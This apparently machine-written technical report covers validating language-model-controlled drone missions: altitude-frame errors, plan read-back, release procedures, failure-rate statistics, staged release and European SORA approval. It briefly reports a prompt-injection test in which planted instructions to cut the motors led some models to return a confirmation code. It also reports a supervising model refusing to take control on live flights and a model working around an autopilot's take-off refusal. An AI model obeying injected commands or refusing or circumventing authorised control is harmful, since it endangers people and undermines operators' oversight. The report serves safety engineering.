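### An altitude-frame error at the tower

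Suppose the pad is 200 m above sea level and the accepted plan sets the photo heights at 210, 220 and 230 m above sea level. In rehearsal, the drone takes its pictures 10, 20 and 30 m above the pad, and the plan passes. Someone then opens the plan in a ground program that saves every waypoint as a height above home. In a common mission file format, this changes one digit per waypoint, from 0 to 3.

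The drone now climbs to 210 m above the pad for its first photograph, 175 m above the top of the tower, and photographs the sky. Two of the safety checks would still pass. The drone stays 15 m from the tower's centre line, which satisfies the 10 m limit. Flying an extra 200 m each way at 2 m/s takes 200 seconds and, at 250 W, uses about 14 Wh, so the drone would land with 31 Wh, well above its reserve.

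The comparison of the two files has to include the frame, because the coordinates and altitudes are the same in both. A maximum height in the geofence would give some protection if the comparison failed.

A plan can also start from heights measured in a way the aircraft can't accept. *ADR 0120 elevations*, a design note from the drone-delivery company DroneUp, points out that MAVLink has frames for height above sea level, home and the ground, but none for height above the ellipsoid. If ellipsoid heights at the site are 30 m greater than sea-level heights, sending them as sea-level heights without converting them puts every photo point 30 m too high.

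Using heights above home avoids both errors but makes the plan depend on the home position. ArduPilot normally sets home from satellite navigation when the drone starts up on the ground, and the user can move home during the flight. With the road take-off in the table, the drone would take its photographs from 8 m too low even though its file matched the rehearsed one.

### What a rehearsal can cover

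| Form of mission | What the operator can freeze | What a rehearsal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed waypoint plan | The whole plan | One intended track |
| Program with branches | The code | A set of branches, if the simulation triggers each one |
| Model deciding in flight | The prompt, the available functions, the limits and perhaps the model version | A sample of its behaviour |

If the plan is fixed, the real autopilot receives the same instructions as the simulated one, but wind, sensor errors or a failsafe can still change the drone's path.

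For a program, the operator has to count the possible paths. Suppose the tower program checks the battery before each of three photographs, sends the drone home if the charge is low, and retakes a blurred picture once. The drone can go home in 1 way before the first photograph, 2 ways before the second and 4 ways before the third, depending on which earlier pictures it retook, and it can finish the mission in 8 ways. These 15 paths take about nine minutes to simulate at ten times normal speed. If the program could retake pictures without limit, no set of rehearsals would cover every path.

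A frozen program may also depend on something outside the file. If it uses a language model to check whether each picture is blurred, a new model version could give different answers and make the program take a different branch in flight than it did in simulation.

When a model chooses each command in flight, it can respond to situations that no rehearsal covered. On one real aircraft in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, a model found that the motors were already armed and the autopilot refused to take off. The model checked the flight mode and used a relative movement command to make the aircraft climb instead. This was resourceful, but the same freedom would let a model choose an untested route around a tower.

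Even 100 successful rehearsals in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the same model and prompt in similar conditions. The operator can reduce the uncertainty by having the model choose among a few fixed plans that have each passed rehearsal.

### Uploading the plan and reading it back

MAVLink handles the mission, the geofence and the rally points (alternative places to return to) as three separate plans. After uploading each one, the ground software can read it back:

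1. The ground software asks the drone for its list.
2. The drone replies with the number of items.
3. The ground software requests each item in order, and the drone sends it.
4. The ground software acknowledges the complete list.

If a message goes missing, the sender tries again, so a poor radio link should not leave gaps. MAVLink recommends waiting 250 milliseconds for an item, with up to five retries.

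The returned list may differ from the uploaded one even when the upload worked, because ArduPilot puts the home position in the first entry and rounds some values. An operator can allow for this by uploading the same file to a simulated autopilot with the same firmware and reading it back. The two returned lists should match, apart from any difference in home position.

Other differences are dangerous. If an ArduPilot upload fails partway, the drone may hold a mixture of the old and new missions. A tower plan could then end with waypoints from yesterday's survey. The operator should upload the whole plan again and repeat the comparison.

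A matching read-back shows that the drone has stored the right values, but leaves several questions open:

- **Whether the autopilot will obey every item.** ArduPilot accepts items that its type of vehicle doesn't understand, then skips them during the mission. Liang and colleagues found that it also accepts a negative delay and carries on immediately, so a sign error could remove a 20-second wait. PX4 accepts an instruction to force the motors to disarm but drops the "force" part before carrying it out. A rehearsal with the same firmware can reveal such faults.
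- **Whether the mission still respects the geofence.** Liang and colleagues found that PX4 does not reliably recheck a loaded mission when the operator adds a no-fly zone. The drone can accept the new zone and then fly into it.
- **Whether the drone will fly the mission at all.** Ramos Silva and Burke's server sometimes accepted a plan and never flew it.
- **Whether the plan will stay there.** Another program connected to the drone could replace it a minute later.

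Plan identifiers help with the last problem. Under MAVLink's message definitions, a drone that supports them gives each stored plan an identifier and broadcasts it about once a second. The identifier must change whenever the plan does. An identifier of zero means the drone has no plan or doesn't support the feature. Each autopilot can calculate identifiers in its own way, so they can show that a plan has changed since the first read-back but can't replace that read-back.

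### A release procedure

1. **Freeze the accepted version.** Save the mission, geofence and rally points in the format that the drone will receive, with the parameter file, firmware version and test results. Record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits it. For a program, include the software libraries it uses. For a live model, save the prompt, the function descriptions and the exact model version.
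2. **Upload the frozen files.** Check the hashes first, and don't ask the model to produce the plan again. Upload the geofence before the mission, so that the autopilot checks the mission against the current boundaries.
3. **Read everything back.** Compare all three plans item by item, including commands, frames and order.
4. **Compare the parameters.** Read them afresh from the drone, because MAVLink's *Parameter Protocol* warns that a ground program's saved copy can miss changes made elsewhere. PX4 can send a hash of all its parameter names and values, which quickly shows whether anything has changed since the last check. That hash won't match the simulator's, since some values have to differ, so the first comparison needs the full list.
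5. **Compare the firmware.** The drone reports a version number and usually part of a code identifying the source version. ROS's *mavlink_msg_autopilot_version.h* says this code is "not an unique identifier", so anyone who builds their own firmware should also keep a hash of the installed file.
6. **Repeat the rehearsal with current conditions.** Use the actual take-off point, the day's wind at flight height, the battery's measured energy and any new obstacles. For the tower, this takes about a minute on a powerful desktop.
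7. **Check again just before take-off.** Confirm that the home position is correct, the plan identifiers have not changed and the mission will start at its first item.

Loading a parameter file does not prove that the drone has adopted every setting in it. According to MAVLink's description of bulk parameter transfers, ArduPilot silently skips names it doesn't recognise. If a firmware update had renamed a battery failsafe setting, loading an old file could leave that setting at the wrong value.

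A script can make most of these comparisons. It should run outside the language model's control and block the flight if it finds an unapproved difference.

### Which changes in flight need a new rehearsal

| Change during the flight | New rehearsal? |
|---|---|
| Pause, return home or land | No, if the operator has already tested that command at that stage |
| Skip a photo point | Yes, unless the operator has tested that skip |
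| Move or add a waypoint, or change speed | Yes |
| Add a no-fly zone | Yes, after uploading the mission again |
| Move the home position | Yes, including the return flight |
| Switch to another accepted plan | Yes, unless the operator has tested the switch from that stage |

Skipping a waypoint can be dangerous because it creates a new leg. In the earlier plan, neighbouring photo points are 90 degrees apart around the tower, so the first and third are on opposite sides. If someone tells the drone to skip the second, it takes the shortest path to the third and flies into the tower.

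Changing a drone's home position can change where a later failsafe sends it. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 doesn't consistently check a new home position against the no-fly zones, so an order to return can send the drone into one. They also found that a pause command can change the reported mode to Hold while the drone continues to the next waypoint, so the operator should confirm that the drone has slowed down.

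If an operator uploads a new mission while ArduPilot is flying another, the drone finishes its current waypoint before switching to the new mission. The rehearsal therefore has to start from the drone's current position, speed and waypoint, and include the switch.

In-flight replanning can also disrupt progress tracking. DroneUp's *ADR 0252 missionitem identity and progress reporting* describes a system that counted completed items to detect the end of a mission. Once operators could replan during a flight, the system sometimes never received the last update and recorded the mission as unfinished. One delivery also consists of several PX4 missions, so freezing a single mission file would leave the rest of the delivery open to change.

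The drone may have too little energy to replan safely. If a new tower plan takes two minutes to write, rehearse and approve, the drone uses about 8 Wh hovering in the meantime. The mission has 25 Wh above its reserve in calm air but only 5 Wh in a 7 m/s wind along the route, so in that wind the drone should go home instead.

A person should approve the new plan through a channel that the model cannot use. On Ramos Silva and Burke's server, models confirmed dangerous commands by returning a one-time code. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors, some models returned the code, and the server carried out the command on the simulated drone.

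### The Stottler Henke flights

Live flights by the software company Stottler Henke show that a system can pass extensive simulation and still meet new problems in the air. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan describe a search by three ArduPilot-controlled quad-planes, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. A person prepared the waypoints in advance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o divided them among the aircraft and issued commands through a fixed set of functions.

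In simulation, the system divided waypoints among the aircraft and handled faults such as an early battery failure. It then made four live flights, with a safety pilot for each aircraft and an outside team observing.

| Flight | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | In windy conditions, one aircraft missed its last waypoint and never started its return; it needed a manual override |
| 2 | The supervising model refused to take control after take-off, reporting that safety conditions were not met |
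| 3 | The same refusal occurred, despite changes to the code |
| 4 | After changes to the prompt, the flight succeeded, including an unplanned reassignment of waypoints |

Ludwig and colleagues count flights 1 and 4 as successful, with one exception in flight 1. Their definition of success required every aircraft to start its return without a pilot's help, so strictly only flight 4 met it.

The first failure happened because the return depended on reaching the last waypoint. A simulation with strong enough wind might have exposed this flaw, and a separate time or battery limit could have brought the aircraft home anyway.

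Ludwig and colleagues did not establish the cause of the refusals, but they suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude. The simulated aircraft had taken off by themselves, whereas pilots launched the real ones and handed them over at altitude. The handover had worked on flight 1, so even one successful live flight was not enough to show that it was reliable. When the model refused, the operator kept repeating the command, which suggests that a rehearsal should include the operator and a fallback procedure as well as the aircraft.

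The team also found undocumented differences in how drone manufacturers implement ArduPilot's interface, which a simulator running standard ArduPilot would not reproduce. An operator could look for these differences on the ground by recording messages from the actual aircraft and giving them to the model in a test. Ludwig and colleagues used a similar method without vehicles, replaying prompts from earlier runs while a second model checked the answers.

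On flight 4, the operator asked for one aircraft to return early and another to take over its waypoints. The models did this correctly, and the team had tried similar requests in simulation. But the prompt had changed since those simulations, so they had tested a different version of the system. The release procedure above would have required new rehearsals with the changed prompt before takeoff.

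## Deciding when simulated results justify unattended flight

Stottler Henke had safety pilots ready when its live flights ran into problems that simulation had not shown. An operator who wants to stop watching has to show that the mission no longer needs that protection. For the tower, the argument would run like this:

1. The plan passed in simulation.
2. The simulated conditions represent those the drone will meet.
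3. The simulator is accurate wherever an error could change the verdict.
4. The test oracle is right.
5. The drone will fly the same plan.
6. The risk is therefore acceptable without a watcher.

If each of the five premises independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 77%. Even if all five were true, the conclusion would not follow without an estimate of how much harm a failure would do and how often someone watching the flight would have prevented it.

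| Step | Can more simulation support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The plan passed | Yes, with repeated runs | Nothing |
| The conditions are representative | Partly, by covering a wider range | Weather records, a site survey and flight logs |
| The simulator is accurate | No | Comparison with flights of the same aircraft |
| The oracle is right | Partly, with flights that have known verdicts | The operator's judgement of the criteria and of real photographs |
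| The drone flies the same plan | No | A read-back from the aircraft |
| The risk is acceptable | No | A failure rate from real flights, and the likely harm |

### What a series of clean flights shows

Suppose a mission fails at a constant rate p and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

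The approximation is good above about 30 runs. The times below are for the six-minute tower flight, with the simulator running at ten times normal speed.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time in simulation | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 20 | 14% | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 35 minutes | 6 hours |
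| 300 | 1% | 3 hours | 30 hours |

AeroEval's three real flights without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The 300 simulated runs lower the bound to 1%, but only for the simulated drone in the simulated conditions. If the simulated wind never exceeded 6 m/s, for example, the bound doesn't cover a flight in 8 m/s wind.

The runs also have to be a random sample of the expected conditions. A search for failures is a harder test, but 3/n doesn't apply to it because its conditions are chosen deliberately. The formula also doesn't apply if the runs are near copies of one another. If an operator flies 30 wind settings ten times each and the setting decides the result, the 300 runs count as 30, and the bound is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by giving a run that follows a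 failure its own probability of failing.

The bound is also weaker if the oracle misses failures. If it misses a quarter of them at random, as AeroEval's judge did in its small test, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.3%. If it always misses one type of failure, such as a blurred photograph, no number of runs can bound how often that type occurs.

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the operator then changes the plan, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different plan.

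#### Using earlier evidence to reduce the number of flights

If an operator already has good reasons to trust the aircraft, conservative Bayesian inference can combine that confidence with test results, using the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the operator's beliefs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists this method among the most common ways to estimate failure rates for self-driving cars.

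Suppose the operator is 90% sure, before any test flights, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no more than 1%. The most pessimistic version of that belief puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n clean flights, the odds in favour of the lower rate are:

odds = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

If the operator starts out 90% sure, the odds reach the required 19 to 1 after 83 flights, compared with 299 for the simple bound. Starting at 50% raises the requirement to 326 flights. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these starting assumptions. Clean simulated runs alone can't justify starting at 90%, because the simulator's accuracy is one of the assumptions in question.

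### A fault that appeared only in real take-offs

In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe a fault that troubled their search-and-rescue drones for several months. It affected about one in seven real take-offs and never appeared in the simulator. They don't give its cause, but they note that some faults, especially those that depend on exact timing, may occur only in the real world.

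A fault that occurs on one take-off in seven has a 1 − (6/7)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n real take-offs. Three flights would miss it 63% of the time, and ten would miss it 21% of the time. An operator would need 20 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Simulated flights would not reveal this fault, even if the operator ran a million of them.

The team also needed real take-offs to check any repair. The simulator had never reproduced the fault, so a clean simulation could not show whether the repair had worked.

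### Comparing success in simulation and in the air

Few studies directly compare simulated and real flights of drones controlled by language models. The largest covered here is a benchmark by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. Models that accept images had to find, approach or follow a target and report when they reached it. Five of the models then made 20 real flights each with a small DJI Tello.

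| Model | Success in simulation | Success in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 30% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, with extra training on drone actions | 31.2% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Park and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can serve as a proxy before flying. That seems fair for ruling out the weakest models, since the one that never succeeded in simulation never succeeded in the air either. It is much less convincing for approving a mission, because the best model in real flight ranked only third of these five in simulation.

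The averages also hid a complete failure on one task. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 55% of the simulated tests with a visible moving target, but in none of five real ones. If its true success rate had still been 55%, the chance of five failures in a row would have been about 2%. Park and colleagues blame the failures on delay. The model took 3.5 seconds per step in simulation, and the real video and command links added more. The specially trained model took 0.6 seconds per step and succeeded in three of its five flights on the same task.

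The two sets of tests differed in other ways. The simulated drone used AirSim's simple flight controller instead of PX4, and the real targets included an egg and an umbrella. An uploaded waypoint plan would avoid most of the delay, so for the tower, these results matter most if the model controls the drone with live calls.

In *LEO-RobotAgent* (Chen, Luo and Meng, 2025), a drone had to find an object and hover above it. It succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten real ones. Chen and colleagues call these rates close, but ten trials of each are too few to establish that, and the real drone also had to drop an iron ball into a container. Some real failures came from errors in flight control and in locating objects, which kept the drone from hovering precisely over the container.

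Chen and colleagues argue that a model reasons the same way whether the drone is real or simulated, so any gap between simulated and real results comes mainly from the robot and its tools. The moving-target flights show that this offers little reassurance. A model can choose the right action for the image it received and still lose the target, because the image is out of date by the time the drone acts.

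In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025) built digital copies of their PX4 quadcopter and the netted room where it flew. Three of the four language models they tried always gave valid commands, but the best pairing of language and vision models completed only 40% of its 20 simulated missions. The same pairing then flew the real drone while an operator stood ready to take over. Lim and colleagues show one successful sequence but don't report the success rate in real flights or the number of takeovers, so we can't tell how well the simulated rate predicted real performance. The small models they used are also well behind current ones.

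Faults found in simulation carry over more often, though not always, as when four of SaFUZZ's six replayed failures recurred on a real drone.

### Comparing the tracks

Estimating a success rate takes many flights, but comparing real and simulated tracks can reveal an inaccurate simulator after only a few. Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017) sent the same commands to a real quadcopter and to one simulated in AirSim, which they developed. They measured the Hausdorff distance between the tracks, which is the furthest that any point on either track lies from the other. It was 1.47 m for a circle and 0.65 m for a square.

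A 1.47 m difference would be harmless at a photo point with 5 m to spare, but it could take the drone inside the 10 m limit on the earlier plan's leg, which passes 10.6 m from the tower's centre.

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, got a closer match by adjusting the simulated site. A real PX4 drone had flown around a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist, their obstacle-placing tool, adjusted a simulated box until the simulated track resembled the real one. The largest gap between matched points averaged about 1.1 m. By another measure, the simulated track differed from the real one about as much as repeated simulated flights differed from each other.

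The test used a single real flight, and the tool had that flight's track to copy. It therefore shows that the simulator can reproduce a known flight, which is easier than predicting a new one. The ten searches also ended with different boxes, so a matching track does not prove that the simulated site is correct.

*Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes routinely comparing simulated and real flights, using the same monitoring scripts for both. The paper presents this as a research plan and does not yet measure how much the two differ.

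An operator can already do a simple version:

1. Write down the predicted track, flight time and energy use before the real flight.
2. Fly the plan well away from obstacles and record the wind. Measure the track with a receiver accurate to a few centimetres instead of relying on the autopilot's estimate.
3. Simulate the flight again with the recorded wind, and compare it with the real one.
4. Subtract the largest position difference from the clearance in later rehearsals.

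Flight time and energy use need a separate comparison, because two drones can follow the same path at very different speeds. These comparisons may still leave other parts of the simulator untested. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* acknowledges that recording the simulated position exactly does not make the aerodynamics realistic. Its tests did not cover motor delays, voltage drops or mechanical responses.

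### The case for relying on simulation

A fair argument for relying on simulation is that real flights are a poor way to look for rare dangers. Three hours of simulation can include more dangerous situations than years of ordinary flights. Nobody would deliberately give a real drone a 10 m position error beside a water tower, but in simulation the operator can repeat that fault at every stage of the mission, then test the repaired plan under the same conditions.

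Past bugs support this. Timperley and colleagues examined 228 bugs that ArduPilot's developers had fixed. Only 10 required physical hardware to trigger or observe, 22 depended on surroundings such as wind, and 13 required events to happen at the same time. SaFUZZ's simulations also found faults that real flights had missed.

But developers had already found and fixed the 228 bugs. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate the collection because they are easier to report and repair. Their count measures how many known bugs a simulator could reproduce, which may be very different from the share of all faults it would reveal. The count also covers only bugs in the autopilot's code, so it excludes faults such as a badly surveyed tower or a worn motor.

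For rare failures with separate causes, a simple sum shows what extra simulation can achieve:

failure rate in flight ≈ rate from causes in the simulator + rate from causes it leaves out

If the simulator is accurate for the causes of failure it includes, 300 simulated runs without a failure indicate that those causes make less than about 1% of flights fail. Twenty real flights without a failure indicate that the failure rate from all causes is below 14%. Another 3,000 simulated runs without a failure would lower the 1% bound, but causes the simulator omits could still make as many as 14% of flights fail.

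*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible where people can have high confidence in a realistic simulation. That condition is reasonable, but meeting it takes real flights. Simulation is the better tool for finding faults, and a clean result is good grounds for starting supervised flights, but it isn't enough to end the supervision.

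The tower drone takes off, cruises, hovers and lands in much the same way on every job, so 300 clean flights on other missions with the same aircraft, firmware and settings are good evidence about those parts of the flight. The route around the tower still needs its own flights because the other missions didn't test it.

### Releasing a mission in stages

Agrawal and colleagues recommend testing in order of increasing realism, from separate components to simulation, HITL and the field, because a failure does less harm at the earlier levels. Chambers and colleagues similarly narrowed their tests, running 700 fully simulated tests of how pilots and drones interact and then choosing 29 for real people to repeat with a simulated drone. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 to be problematic. The team took a test outdoors only after a safety review.

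The stages below for the tower mission start after the rehearsal is complete. The numbers are suggestions, and the law may require more. At 1,500 m, the full mission is beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so the pilot can't see the drone well enough to control it by eye. The first watched flights should therefore be in an open field, with the same photo points around an imaginary tower.

| Stage | Entry conditions | What the watcher contributes | What sends the mission back |
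|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Agreed criteria and a tested oracle | Judges unclear results and photographs | Any broken criterion |
| Cage | 300 clean random runs, and passes in the chosen fault tests | Cuts the motors; notices vibration or a hesitant take-off | A failed take-off or an unexplained response |
| Watched flight in a field | 20 clean caged take-offs; the pilot has practised taking over | Sees the drone's real height and movement; takes control | Any intervention, or a track outside the allowed difference |
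| Watched BVLOS | 20 clean field flights; the return and lost-link responses work in the air | Checks video, battery and wind; orders a return; an observer at the tower checks clearance | Any intervention, missed photograph or unexpected energy use |
| Unattended | Enough clean BVLOS flights for the chosen risk limit | Nobody intervenes in time; a person reviews the log and pictures afterwards | Any unexpected failsafe or close approach |

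A cage like the ones Ramos Silva and Burke used is too small for the tower route, but it is an easy place to repeat take-offs. Twenty caged take-offs would probably reveal a fault like the one in *HIFuzz*, unless the fault depended on conditions outside the cage.

After a change to the plan, firmware, settings or site, the operator has to test the mission in simulation again. Which real flights the operator then has to repeat depends on what changed. A new photo height may require repeating only the field and tower flights, while new firmware requires repeating the cage flights too. If a flight fails in a way the simulator can't reproduce, a successful simulation won't show that the repair worked, so the operator has to test the repair in real flights, starting in the cage.

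#### What a watcher can and cannot prevent

A person watching the flight is most useful when trouble develops slowly. In August 2023, one of Chambers and colleagues' drones had a wrong altitude reading and flew dangerously close to the ground on its way home. The pilot took control and prevented a crash.

Earlier that year, another pilot made matters worse after a drone crossed a geofence for which the pilot had set no response. The throttle was in the wrong position, and the pilot lost track of where the drone was going and acted too late. The drone climbed to 734 feet, above the 400-foot legal limit. Having a person with a transmitter is therefore not enough. The pilot needs a clear job, and the takeover itself needs testing. In three of the team's simulated tests, a pilot pressed the switch meant to stop the motors. One drone landed, one flew home and one crashed after its onboard program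 conflicted with the pilot's command.

At the tower, an observer on the ground might notice a slow position drift before it used up the 5 m margin. A remote observer looking only at a map would not, because the map shows the autopilot's mistaken position estimate. No observer can do much about a fast fault close to the tower, because at 10 m/s the drone travels 20 m during a two-second reaction.

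When deciding whether to let the drone fly unattended, the operator should count every intervention as a failure. A flight that a pilot rescued may have produced perfect photographs, but it would probably have failed without the pilot.

#### Choosing the risk limit

A simple calculation shows how much protection the watcher provides:

accidents per flight = f × (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose 1% of flights go wrong, automatic protection makes 80% of those safe, and a person watching saves 75% of the rest. The drone then has an accident once in 2,000 flights with a watcher and once in 500 without one. The operator has to decide whether that fourfold increase is acceptable. This depends on what is under the route, because a crash that would destroy only the drone in an empty field could kill someone on a road.

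The operator estimates f and w from the watched flights, and tests of the failsafes help to estimate a. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of tower missions go wrong, the operator needs 59 BVLOS flights without a failure, or 299 to show that fewer than 1% do. At one flight a week, 59 flights take more than a year and 299 take almost six years.

If the operator wants photographs only once or a few times, it makes more sense to keep a person watching the flight. Unattended flight is easier to justify for a fixed plan that the drone repeats every day over ground where a crash would hurt nobody. A model that makes decisions during flight is harder to approve, and after any change to the model or prompt, the count of simulated test runs starts again from zero.

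After a mission is approved for unattended flight, someone should still watch about one flight in ten and compare each flight's clearance, energy use and photographs with those from earlier flights. If the closest approach shrinks from 14 m to 12 m over a month, regular supervision should resume before the drone reaches the minimum clearance.

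## Using simulation evidence to obtain flight approval

An operator who is satisfied that the tower mission is safe may still need permission to fly it. The tower is 1,500 m from the pad, and the ordinary rules for small drones assume that someone can see the aircraft. A flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) usually needs approval from an aviation authority, which applies its own standard of evidence.

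### What an authority approves

An authority rarely looks at a single mission plan. It approves an operation, an aircraft design or an operator.

| Subject of the approval | What it covers | What simulation can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | A type of flight within limits on area, height and weather | The drone stays within the limits, and the emergency procedures work |
| Aircraft design | Reliability, response to failures and behaviour in bad weather | The design copes with faults that are hard to cause in flight |
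| Operator | Staff, training, maintenance and procedures | The crew can handle an emergency |

Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on its drone rules, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), an operator can define the flight area as a corridor for each route or as a larger volume that allows many similar flights along different paths. The larger volume suits missions written by a language model because the plan can change from one flight to the next without a new approval. Rehearsal in simulation then becomes part of the operator's flight-planning procedure, and no plan flies until a simulated flight has stayed inside the approved volume.

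### How Europe decides how much proof to ask for

European operators usually apply for BVLOS approval with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), and EASA adopted its own edition in September 2025. The method aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the flight. Its ten steps come down to this:

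1. The operator describes the flight and its area.
2. The drone's size and top speed, and the number of people below, give a ground-risk class. Measures such as a parachute can lower it.
3. The chance of meeting a crewed aircraft gives an air-risk class from a to d.
4. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI.
5. The SAIL sets how much the operator has to prove for each of 17 safety objectives. A separate set of requirements covers keeping the drone inside its area.

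| Air-risk class | Ground-risk class 2 or lower | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV |
| b | II | II | III | IV |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Ground-risk class 6 leads to SAIL V or VI and class 7 to SAIL VI. Anything higher is outside SORA.

Suppose the tower mission has ground-risk class 3 and air-risk class b, which makes it SAIL II. If observers along the route keep the drone in sight and scan the sky for other aircraft, the operator can lower the air-risk class by one, though not to a. With observers, a mission with the same ground risk that starts in class c is also SAIL II. Without them, it stays in class c and is SAIL IV, and EASA has to verify the drone's design. More simulated runs would not change this, because they don't measure how often crewed aircraft pass through the area. The operator would have to reduce the air risk in some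 other way.

#### Safety and proof of safety

SORA distinguishes a measure's integrity, meaning how well it reduces risk, from its assurance, meaning how certain anyone can be of that reduction. The measure's overall rating, called robustness, is the lower of the two. For example, a geofence that works very well still has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the operator's word.

- With low assurance, the operator declares that the measure is good enough.
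- With medium assurance, the operator normally supplies evidence as well.
- With high assurance, the authority, or a body it designates, verifies the claim.

Simulation mostly adds assurance, because successful runs make the operator more certain about the drone without making it safer. Simulation improves safety only when a failed run leads someone to change the plan, the settings or the limits.

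### Where SORA accepts simulation

At SAIL II, six of the 17 objectives require no proof to the authority, and ten require only low robustness. The remaining objective, on operational procedures, requires medium robustness. For this objective, the operator has to use flight tests, simulation or another means the authority accepts to show that the contingency and emergency procedures are adequate. Simulation qualifies only if "the representativeness of the simulation means is proven valid for the intended purpose" and the results are positive.

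| What the operator or designer has to show | SAIL I | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV to VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency and emergency procedures work | A declaration, with tests of the emergency procedures | Flight tests, valid simulation or another accepted means | As for II, and the authority validates the tests and simulations | As for III |
| Crew members coordinate properly | A declaration | A declaration | Flight tests, valid simulation or another accepted means | IV as for III; at V and VI the authority also validates them |
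| The drone can operate in the stated weather | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence such as tests, analysis or simulation, and the designer's statement | EASA's verification at IV; a type certificate at V and VI |

A type certificate is the formal design approval that crewed aircraft need.

The procedures objective calls for proof about abnormal situations, which a nominal rehearsal doesn't include. The closest match is the fault injection described earlier, such as losing GNSS halfway to the tower or ordering a return into a headwind. EASA gives complete loss of GNSS as an example of a fault for which the operator should describe how the crew detects it and responds. A simulated flight can test the drone's part of that response, but if the procedure depends on a person, that person has to take part in the test.

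At SAIL III and above, any flight tests of the procedures must cover the drone's full range of permitted speeds and conditions, or be demonstrably harsher than the real operation. The text, read literally, still lets an operator choose simulation instead of flight tests. But the authority then has to validate the simulation, so the operator would do well to ask which evidence it will accept before running thousands of simulated flights.

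Simulation can also help show that the drone will stay in its area. For medium containment, the operator can use flight tests or a valid simulation to prove the procedure for ending a flight. For low containment, the operator has to test that procedure, but the text doesn't specify how. The tower mission would need only low containment if the drone is no more than 1 m across and flies slower than 25 m/s, the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre, and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km.

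### Replacing arguments with flight hours

A record of uneventful flying can replace the separate proof that procedures are adequate. EASA sets these minimum totals, with no loss of control during the test:

| SAIL | Flight hours | Rate of loss of control they rule out, with 95% confidence | Six-minute tower flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | More than about 1 in 10 hours | 300 |
| II | 300 | More than about 1 in 100 hours | 3,000 |
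| III | 3,000 | More than about 1 in 1,000 hours | 30,000 |

Each rate is 3 divided by the number of hours, the same rule that gave the failure-rate bounds for clean flights. SORA allows rates this high, even with a target of one death per million hours, because most of the protection at low SAILs comes from flying where a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone.

Simulated hours can't count toward this table. The conditions require an adequate sample of aircraft, and limits on the life of parts that wear out, based on the most heavily used aircraft. The hours must also cover the full range of the intended operation and be flown under the same procedures. The drone's designer can supply them, and an authority may combine the hours of operators with equivalent aircraft, procedures and training. EASA's text is inconsistent about SAIL IV, since one passage allows this method at that level and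 another describes it as infeasible.

An operator can also use the hours to earn a wider approval. In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the operator could fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre if nothing else about the operation changes. This resembles the staged release described earlier, but the later stages need far more flying than most single-route operators will do.

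### Showing that the simulation is credible

A simulator can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another, so "valid for the intended purpose" is a hard standard to meet. An operator can divide the argument that a simulator is valid into four parts.

Verification means checking that the simulation does what its builders intended. For the tower mission, the operator would show that the simulated tower stands at its surveyed coordinates, that the wind acts on the drone and that the battery can run down. PX4's default battery settings would fail the last check, so the file could not use simulations run with those settings as evidence that the drone returns when its battery is low.

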